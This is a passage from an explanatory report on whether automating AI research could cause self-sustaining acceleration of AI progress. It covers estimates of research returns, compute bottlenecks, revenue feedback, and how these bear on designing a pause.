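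The effect on the crossing is easiest to see in a project whose steps have to happen in order. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and AI systems take over the coding. While they code at human speed, making them 1% faster speeds up the project by 0.5%. Once they code ten times as fast as people, coding takes up only 9% of the shortened project. Making them another 1% faster then speeds up the project by only 0.09%, although they still do the same tasks as before.

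To compensate, AI systems have to take over more of the tasks. The table gives the share of tasks they must do before progress accelerates by itself, measured by the time people would need for those tasks. Like the Cobb–Douglas case, this is only an illustration.

| r | AI works at human speed (same as 1/r) | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never | never | never |
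| 1.2 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1.89 | 53% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 3.6 | 28% | 79% | 97.5% |

The crossing depends heavily on r in the first column, but in the last it is close to full automation for every value of r above one. If research tasks hold each other back as strongly as the last column assumes, it matters less whether r is 1.2 or 3.6 and more which tasks AI systems still can't do.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect. When AI systems take over the coding, the people who used to write code can help with the other half of the work. Without their help, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the speed of the project. If their help makes the other half go twice as fast, the limit is fourfold. Tadepalli's model allows people to move between tasks in this way, and uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, a little above the 0.5 implied by the example. At that value, his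 formula limits the gain in research output to about sixfold when AI systems can do half the tasks, but this limit rises to more than 360-fold when they can do 90%.

Making AI labour more plentiful weakens the feedback, because the remaining human tasks take up more and more of the time, but automating those tasks strengthens it again. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both AI efficiency and the automated share of tasks to rise fast enough.

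Human labour is only one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also list shortages of experimental compute and inference compute, which would weaken the response of research to capability. A shortage of training compute or good data would instead slow the growth of capability itself. According to the METR note, there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, and a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

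### When AI revenue buys more compute

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips. In practice, better AI systems earn more money, and AI companies use money to buy chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to their model, and the condition becomes a sum of three parts that must exceed one:

- the three-term product from before, for the core feedback loop;
- the gain in capability when revenue pays for more training compute and data;
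- the gain in algorithmic progress when revenue pays for more experimental and inference compute.

We can add the economic loops to the earlier example, in which the three-term product was 0.75. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.1%, and the company's compute purchases rise in proportion. If 1% more training compute raises capability by 2%, the second part is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The third part is also 0.2 if 1% more experimental and inference compute raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The total is 1.15, so progress accelerates even though the software loop is too weak to cause this by itself.

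An r below one therefore no longer rules out acceleration. In the second part, a more capable model brings in revenue, which pays for more training compute, which produces a more capable model, all without better algorithms. If revenue responded strongly enough to capability, this loop alone would be sufficient for acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy, where research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation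 advances fast enough.

The size of the economic effect is hard to establish because estimating it requires five further elasticities, including the response of revenue to capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so expectations about future models may matter more than what current ones earn. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. If AI does little for other firms, the loop that runs through the whole economy will be weak for now. Even a strong economic loop would probably be slower than the software loop, because new chips require factories and data centres.

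Someone designing a pause would have to decide which feedback loops to count. Counting the revenue loop lowers the capability level at which progress starts to accelerate. But as long as the software loop is too weak to sustain itself alone, a government can still stop that acceleration by limiting the supply of chips. In the example, freezing new compute would lower the total from 1.15 to 0.75, and progress would slow down.

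## Estimates of the returns from past software progress

Researchers have estimated the returns parameter r from the history of several kinds of software, and most of their central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4. For language models, the estimate of r is above one with one way of counting research effort and below one with another.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimates divide the growth rate of efficiency (A) by the growth rate of research effort (R). Jones's law, which puts the percentage growth rate of efficiency at θ × R^λ × A^(−β), shows why this ratio equals r when both grow steadily:

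1. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the expression θ × R^λ × A^(−β) must be constant too.
2. Growth in effort pushes the expression up at λ times the growth rate of effort. Growth in efficiency pulls it down at β times the growth rate of efficiency.
3. The two have to cancel, so λ × (growth of effort) = β × (growth of efficiency).
4. Rearranging gives r = λ/β = (growth of efficiency) ÷ (growth of effort).

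If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, their growth rates are equal and r is 1. If effort only doubles each year while efficiency triples, r is about 1.58, because a tripling is about 1.58 doublings. Growth this fast has to be measured in doublings or logarithms, since dividing the annual percentage increases, 200% by 100%, would wrongly give 2.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can be very inaccurate when growth is not steady. If a field keeps the same number of researchers for years, efficiency still improves, and dividing that improvement by zero staff growth makes the estimated r infinite. A hiring boom makes the estimate too low. Suppose the true r is 1 (with no duplication of effort) and a field's staff and efficiency have long both grown by 10% a year. If staff growth jumps to 50%, efficiency takes time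 to catch up, and the first year's data give an r of about 0.3. AI companies have been hiring much faster than that.

Estimating λ and β separately would avoid the problem, but the law has three unknowns, so this requires measurements of efficiency on at least four dates. For most fields of software, the only data available is an average growth rate over several years. In these cases, Erdil and colleagues start from a broad range of plausible parameter values and narrow it using that one growth rate. Epoch AI concedes that this means learning from a single data point, which leaves no way to test whether the law fits.

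Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the loop strength under full automation. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, his r is 1.2, while the returns parameter is 1.25. Each exceeds one exactly when the other does, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

### Computer chess

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test proposed changes and estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains between 2013 and 2024 into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests. Their central estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The data don't rule out the critical value, which is a little more than one standard error higher.

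Epoch AI gives this result more weight than its other estimates, and regards it as weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration if AI research resembles chess programming. Eth and Davidson give it less weight because, they say, the chess algorithms do not depend on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. But Stockfish adopted neural networks in 2020, and its efficiency jumped. The comparison with AI is still loose, because chess developers can test a change by having the program play games, whereas a new way of training language models may need an expensive training run to test.

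### Counting authors and papers

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. The 90% interval lies wholly above one only for the logic programs, which are further from modern AI than the other three fields, except perhaps linear programming.

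The two AI estimates also measure something slightly different from the quantity used in the theory. The computer vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures the amount of training data. But a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips only if each one takes less compute to run. Eth and Davidson think the compute needed for training and the compute needed for running systems fall at similar rates. They cite OpenAI's work on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months and the efficiency of running the systems doubled every 15.

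Eth and Davidson also give a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they tell readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt". One reason for caution is that nearly half of the families hardly improved at all, and the same method would give those families an r near zero.

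In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill apply the approach to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. They estimate r at 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. This is the most favourable evidence for self-sustaining acceleration from a field close to frontier AI. For computer vision, they estimate 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

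Chan and colleagues use these results in their September 2026 paper to calculate that if r stayed at such levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial.

### Counting a company's staff and chips

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate for language models gives the opposite result. It measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025 instead of by the number of papers. By their figures, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these last two growth rates, 1.1/1.15, gives an r of about 0.96.

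The weight given to compute has little effect on r here. OpenAI's 2024 accounts suggest 59%, and counting only research staff and including their shares in the company gives about 75%, but r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across that range. The choice to count a fast-growing company instead of a slower-growing literature matters more.

The gap between returns of 0.96 and 1.89 matters a great deal for a trigger based on capability level. At 1.89, feedback could become self-sustaining when AI systems supply about half of the research effort, but at 0.96 it would not become self-sustaining with chips held fixed.

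The table lists the main estimates. The ranges for Erdil and colleagues and for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals unless noted otherwise, and the other ranges are judgements.

| Study | Field | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
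| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic programs | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | Wide |
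| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.93–0.99 from the budget share alone |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | Several of the above, adjusted | 1–4 | 0.5–2 if hardware is fixed |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | Computer vision estimate, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

These eleven estimates are not independent. The last two rows start from Erdil and colleagues' work, and several others share both data and method. The number of estimates above one is therefore a poor guide to whether the true value is above one.

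Software research seems to bring higher returns than research in general. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI cites an earlier estimate of 0.32 and got about 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Davidson's estimates for computer hardware are much higher, with an r of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson warn that both hardware figures may be too high, because some of the savings attributed to research came from larger factories and more experienced workers.

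### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

The numerator of the ratio is also uncertain. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long efficiency takes to double in different areas of AI, and these imply yearly gains of about 1.6-fold to tenfold.

| What became more efficient | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
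| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2022 (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 10–18 months | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Training translation systems | 4–6 months | 4- to 8-fold |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 (Epoch AI) | 8 months (5–14) | 2.8-fold (1.8- to 5.3-fold) |
| Price of running language models of equal quality, since late 2021 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

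OpenAI found a doubling time of 25 days for the video game Dota. Sustained for a year, that would mean a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which mainly shows that a short series is a poor guide to a long-run rate. The tenfold fall in the price of running language models also overstates software progress, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since GPT-2, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

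Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months, midway between the estimates for training and running language models. They think this leaves out some progress, because some techniques improve a model after its main training. These include fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a particular use, and scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. A single such technique often improves a model as much as five times more training compute would, at least in particular areas.

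With Ho and Whitfill's figure for the growth of OpenAI's research effort, r is 1.2 if efficiency doubles every six months and 0.9 if it doubles every eight. The critical value of 1 corresponds to a doubling time of 7.2 months, well inside Epoch AI's 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for language models. Even if everyone agreed on how fast research effort had grown, that interval would allow an r anywhere from 0.5 to 1.4.

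More data would narrow the interval, but part of the problem is that a single figure can't fully describe efficiency. An innovation may save more compute on large jobs than on small ones, or greatly reduce the compute needed to pass one narrow test while barely helping with a broader one. Researchers can fix a test and a passing score and track the compute needed to reach it, or fit a statistical model that averages over many systems. Erdil and colleagues consider both approaches better than nothing but neither fully satisfactory. Economists have the same problem with whole countries. Estimates of China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 differ by more than three percentage points a year, depending on the output data they use.

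Ho and Whitfill add that the available data give only an average rate of software progress, so their method must assume a constant rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress in a way that the average doesn't show.

### What the measures of research effort miss

Researchers borrow ideas from other fields, so it is hard to say whose work produced an improvement. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, just as a count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out everything the company learned from universities and competitors.

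Including outside research would probably raise the estimate based on OpenAI. Academic staff and computing power appear to have grown more slowly than those of the leading companies, so a broader measure of research effort would also grow more slowly. Dividing by that lower growth rate gives a higher r. The size of this correction is unknown. Much academic work may be of little use to a frontier company because nobody has shown that it works on very large models.

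Erdil and colleagues make the same point about chess. One could count the people who work on the best chess programs or all researchers worldwide who work on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts so small. The narrow count then gives a lower r than the broad count for the same history.

Research input is no easier to measure by spending than by headcount. When spending is already large, doubling it may partly raise salaries, and the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average. Headcount alone is also flawed, because AI researchers have had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments. Ignoring that compute attributes to researchers progress that it helped produce, and so overstates what more thinking could achieve without it.

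Erdil and colleagues tested which measure predicts progress most accurately and report that often none does significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. Nobody believes that research effort is useless, so the finding means that the data are too thin or too noisy to show the effect. That is a reason to be wary of any r quoted to two decimal places. They also find that r shifts considerably depending on how they model random jumps in progress.

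Ho and Whitfill also question the law itself. Economists devised it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but full automation could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law also sets no upper limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. This objection applies most strongly to predictions about the speed of an explosion, and less clearly to the critical value.

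### Davidson's adjustments

A value of r from the past describes human researchers with more chips every year, whereas the critical value of one is for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* tries to convert one into the other. Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and change it in five steps:

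1. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training can produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones.
2. They raise it to 4 to account for fine-tuning, scaffolding and other improvements after the main training.
3. They cut it to 3 because the compute available for experiments would no longer grow.
4. They cut it to 1.7 because past researchers kept getting larger computers, on which they could find new algorithms that nobody had been able to try before.
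5. They cut it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits.

The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections in both directions nearly cancel, so changing one of them moves the result a long way. In the first step, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest 2.5, so they use 2. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5.

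Davidson and Houlden leave out this conversion in an appendix that counts only reductions in the cost of running AI systems, and they arrive at an r of 1 to 2. That estimate also omits the downward adjustments for fixed hardware and worsening returns. If those adjustments apply there too, r would be below one for most of the range.

The third step could cut r by too much or too little. Davidson and Houlden argue for a small cut because the most informative experiments are about as large as the training of a frontier model. As companies gained compute, their frontier models grew too, so the number of such experiments did not rise. But if researchers need frontier-sized experiments, a fixed stock of chips could seriously constrain a suddenly much larger workforce. Ho and Whitfill's simple model, in which compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, would cut r to a third of its value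 instead of to three-quarters.

The evidence for the fourth step is a comparison between two estimates of efficiency gains in image recognition. OpenAI tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI allowed for better performance on larger computers and found a doubling time of nine months, so Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16. But the gap may not come entirely from larger computers, because OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, and the methods differ in other ways too.

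For the last step, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits, and that r falls by an equal amount with each order of magnitude until it reaches zero. They admit this could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns could collapse much earlier if further gains required huge experiments, or hold up until software was within a factor of ten of the limit. Chips kept improving rapidly for decades, which gives some support to the view that high returns will last.

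Davidson and Houlden put their estimate of r at 1.2, with a range from a third of that to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. They chose this range by judgement; it is not a statistical interval. They treat equal ratios within it as equally likely, which gives a probability of about 58% that r exceeds one, and they round this to 60%. Eth and Davidson made similar corrections a few months earlier, lowering their first guess from a range of 1 to 4 to one of about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stops growing.

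### Whether past returns would last

Full automation could change r in ways these steps don't cover. AI researchers can share databases and run as exact copies, so they might duplicate each other's work less than people do, as Eth and Davidson expect. If less duplication raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8 and left β unchanged, r would rise by a third.

AI systems could also use up the easy discoveries before they take over all the research. If partly automated research had already made software progress ten times as fast for a year or two, the first fully automated researchers would face harder problems than today's data suggest, and r would be lower by the time it determined whether progress became self-sustaining. But a new approach to AI might make more easy improvements available. Eth and Davidson suggest that with chips scarce and researchers plentiful, the field might move towards systems that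 researchers design by hand and train very little, in which case past data on deep learning would be a poor guide.

Historical data also cover only part of the condition in Tadepalli's model, which depends on the spread of automation as well as on efficiency. A high r in the past is weak evidence of how quickly better software will let AI systems do the remaining human tasks, because AI systems could do almost none of the research for most of the period the data cover.

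### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that statistical work on existing data has yielded most of what it can. They think controlled experiments are now the best way forward, and they propose three kinds.

An experiment could measure how much software progress comes from better training data by training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data, then comparing the gains. Historical studies can't separate the effects of data and algorithms because companies change both at once. If better data explain most of the progress, an explosion driven by software alone becomes somewhat less likely, since AI systems might struggle to produce such data without outside sources. But they might not struggle much, because they can already filter data, generate new examples, and check answers in fields such as mathematics.

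Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many useful innovations they find. Random assignment matters because the best-funded companies also tend to attract the best researchers, so comparing companies can't show whether the chips or the people made the difference. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle, and the cuts in Davidson and Houlden's third step could be smaller.

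The third kind would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make discoveries using little compute and apply them to the largest models with some confidence. Otherwise, they would need a large training run to test each promising idea.

None of these experiments would measure r directly. The first two would show which inputs contributed to past progress, and the third would show how far small experiments can replace large ones. Measuring r would require varying research effort for long enough that ideas become harder to find, which could take years. Compute is another obstacle, because testing an algorithm at the frontier requires enough for a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much.

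Better records would be a cheaper way to improve these estimates. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill needed these shares as weights and had to guess them from OpenAI's budget for a single year. With several years of figures from several companies, researchers could at least measure how fast research effort has grown inside frontier developers. They would still have to decide how much of those companies' progress came from work done elsewhere.

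## Whether compute for experiments keeps the loop below one

The case for self-sustaining research assumes that research effort doubles whenever software becomes twice as efficient, because the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. Sceptics reply that researchers also need experiments to find out which training methods work best, and experiments take compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion. Millions of AI researchers might at first get more out of a fixed stock of chips by planning their experiments better. Once they had exhausted those gains, each discovery would still need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

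### How scarce compute changes the condition

Economists would describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let E be experimental compute, L the amount of thinking that human and AI researchers do, a the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking. Then:

research effort = [a × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

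At σ = 1 this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, E^a × L^(1−a). If σ is one or higher, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below one, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however much thinking is added. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more thinking on the same chips, assuming the two inputs have equal weight and researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

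| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that an acceleration from software alone would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

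Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress becomes explosive if AI systems can do all the thinking and the chips are fixed:

- If σ is above one, thinking eventually accounts for nearly all of the research effort, so the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly one, a gain in efficiency enlarges only the thinking part of the effort. The condition becomes (1 − a) × r > 1.
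- If σ is below one, research effort stops growing near its ceiling. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means that each discovery makes further growth easier.

They find a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

The middle case already makes a large difference. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, r has to exceed 3 for the feedback to sustain itself, and none of their central estimates is that high. Partly automated research also needs AI systems to supply more of the thinking. At r = 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the required share rises from 28% to 56% if compute has half the weight, and to 83% if it has two-thirds. At r = 1.89, with half the weight on compute, even full automation falls slightly short of self-sustaining feedback.

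### What AI companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing is very different from AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies. Their data covered OpenAI for 2016–2024, Google's laboratory DeepMind for 2014–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2023–2024. This gave them fewer than 30 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method estimates σ, which measures how easily chips replace people, from how companies respond to relative prices. When staff become more expensive compared with chips, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more chips per employee, and the shift is larger when chips replace people more easily. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies double their compute per employee, σ is 1. If they quadruple it, σ is 2, and if they barely change it, σ is close to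 zero.

Whitfill and Wu applied the method to two versions of the model. The first uses the raw amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). With equal weights, a thousand times as much thinking would speed up research about 330-fold. The second uses the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its frontier training and gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments.

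Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, so they were probably using it in place of labor. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and a frontier model needs a hundred times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times more. Measured by the price of such an experiment, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good replacement.

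The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier training runs. The second version lets researchers learn from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But a fixed ratio changes neither the estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. For smaller experiments to change the outcome, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

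The data are too weak to decide between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had only one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 and assumed from it that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The ratio is also doubtful because it conflicts with the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI that year. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. Many of the wage figures are guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites.

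Whitfill and Wu report that all their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first version's σ fell from far above the critical value to 0.89, just below it. The second version's σ stayed near or below zero in every check. They don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer.

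Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. A much cheaper test than a randomised experiment would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and with both.

### Whether researchers can manage without large experiments

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figures are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas full automation could change it by a factor of thousands or more. Most also measure effects within about a year. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within weeks. AI researchers can also run experiments at a smaller scale, an option that a washing machine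 factory doesn't have.

The figures also account for adding workers but not for making them better. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

He concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings he finds implausible. He thinks unlimited superhuman researchers could probably speed up today's software progress at least tenfold with the same chips, for example by stopping unpromising experiments early and making every part of the system more efficient. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also says that within his range compute would hardly matter in the early stages. The effect looks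 somewhat larger in the table, where a thousand times the thinking makes research 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

He also replies that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments at a given level of capability, as well as more AI researchers. If both double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, which would restore the original condition that progress accelerates when r exceeds one.

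However, this reply also lowers the estimates of r. If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, past researchers benefited too, so their effective research effort grew faster than the estimates assume. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, the number of experiments at a given capability would have grown about 11-fold a year, compared with 3.7-fold for compute alone. Redoing their calculation with this faster growth lowers r from 0.96 to about 0.58. That is still below one, though higher than the 0.32 they would get by keeping r at 0.96 and multiplying it by thinking's one-third weight.

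Sceptics can also answer that only experiments near frontier scale matter. Better software doesn't increase their number, because it makes the frontier model more capable at the same rate as it reduces the compute experiments need. Davidson thinks this argument wrongly predicts that algorithmic progress should have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, at least if researchers have not become much better at learning from small experiments. The large growth in the number of researchers over the same years could have hidden a milder bottleneck.

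Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Erdil on *Estimating Idea Production*, draws the opposite conclusion from history. He points out that the rates of software progress and hardware growth have been strikingly similar, both before and after the rise of deep learning and in other kinds of software too. He takes this as evidence that the two are complements. But growing budgets could have driven both, and researchers can't easily separate the effects of compute and staff when the two rise together.

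Davidson's last reply is that the objection has to hold for every route to better AI. Small experiments, better scaffolding or AI-generated training data might each be enough, and researchers would use whichever route needed the least compute. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion, which he defines as software alone raising effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

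### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Compute could also limit the loop through training. Epoch AI's estimate of progress in language models implies that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the period's main innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for those they couldn't test still gave a factor of less than 100.

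Gundlach and colleagues then compared models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The advantage of even an early type of transformer was 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. The only other gain they found that depended on scale came from a better way to divide compute between larger models and more data, and it was 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain they can account for, measured in logarithms.

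This means efficiency can appear to improve when nobody has discovered anything. If a company trains the same kind of transformer on ever larger computers, its algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise when measured against an ordinary transformer. Any estimate of r has this problem, since growth in efficiency is its numerator. On a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency growth that comes only from larger computers would stop.

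A new discovery could still bring a large gain. Someone who replaced LSTMs with transformers on 2023 chips would have got the full 352-fold improvement without more compute. The harder problem might be finding the next such design, because its advantage may be too small to notice in small experiments. A company short of compute could discard it before testing it at a size where it works.

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study left out reasoning models and other advances since 2023, and did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that scaling up a few innovations may account for much of the measured gain, but adds that most software progress might come from better data.

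Cunningham and colleagues show the consequence with a toy model. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, or C = A × T. They replace it with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, whereas under the usual assumption capability would reach 100,000. In the three-term condition, the response of capability to efficiency drops from one to zero when A reaches T, which stops the feedback through better models however high r is.

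They also give a reason why this might not happen. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to keep getting more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data can't show how well this would work, because frontier companies have never had to try it.

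### The time a training run takes

Training a new model can take months, and Eth and Davidson treat this as a separate obstacle. They expect more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run takes three months and each new model makes training four times as efficient. If the developer puts the whole gain into capability, every run still takes three months. If it instead gives each model twice the effective compute of the last and halves the length of each successive run, the runs take 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into half a year.

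In practice, runs can't become arbitrarily short, and a minimum length would limit how many generations fit into a year. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each generation improved on the last by a larger factor. Ho and Whitfill describe the economist Phil Trammell's proposal to include such delays in the law of idea production by letting the current quality of software limit how much extra research effort can achieve at once. They note that this makes the law harder to estimate.

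### Acceleration that starts and then stops

A σ below one rules out permanent acceleration but still allows temporary acceleration. In the formula above, with AI systems doing all the thinking, progress accelerates as long as r times thinking's current share of research effort exceeds one. That share shrinks as thinking becomes more plentiful. If the share starts at one-half and r is 3.6, acceleration ends when the amount of thinking has grown about 11-fold at a σ of 0.71, 120-fold at 0.83, or 14,000-fold at 0.91. With the same starting share and an r of 1.89, progress never accelerates.

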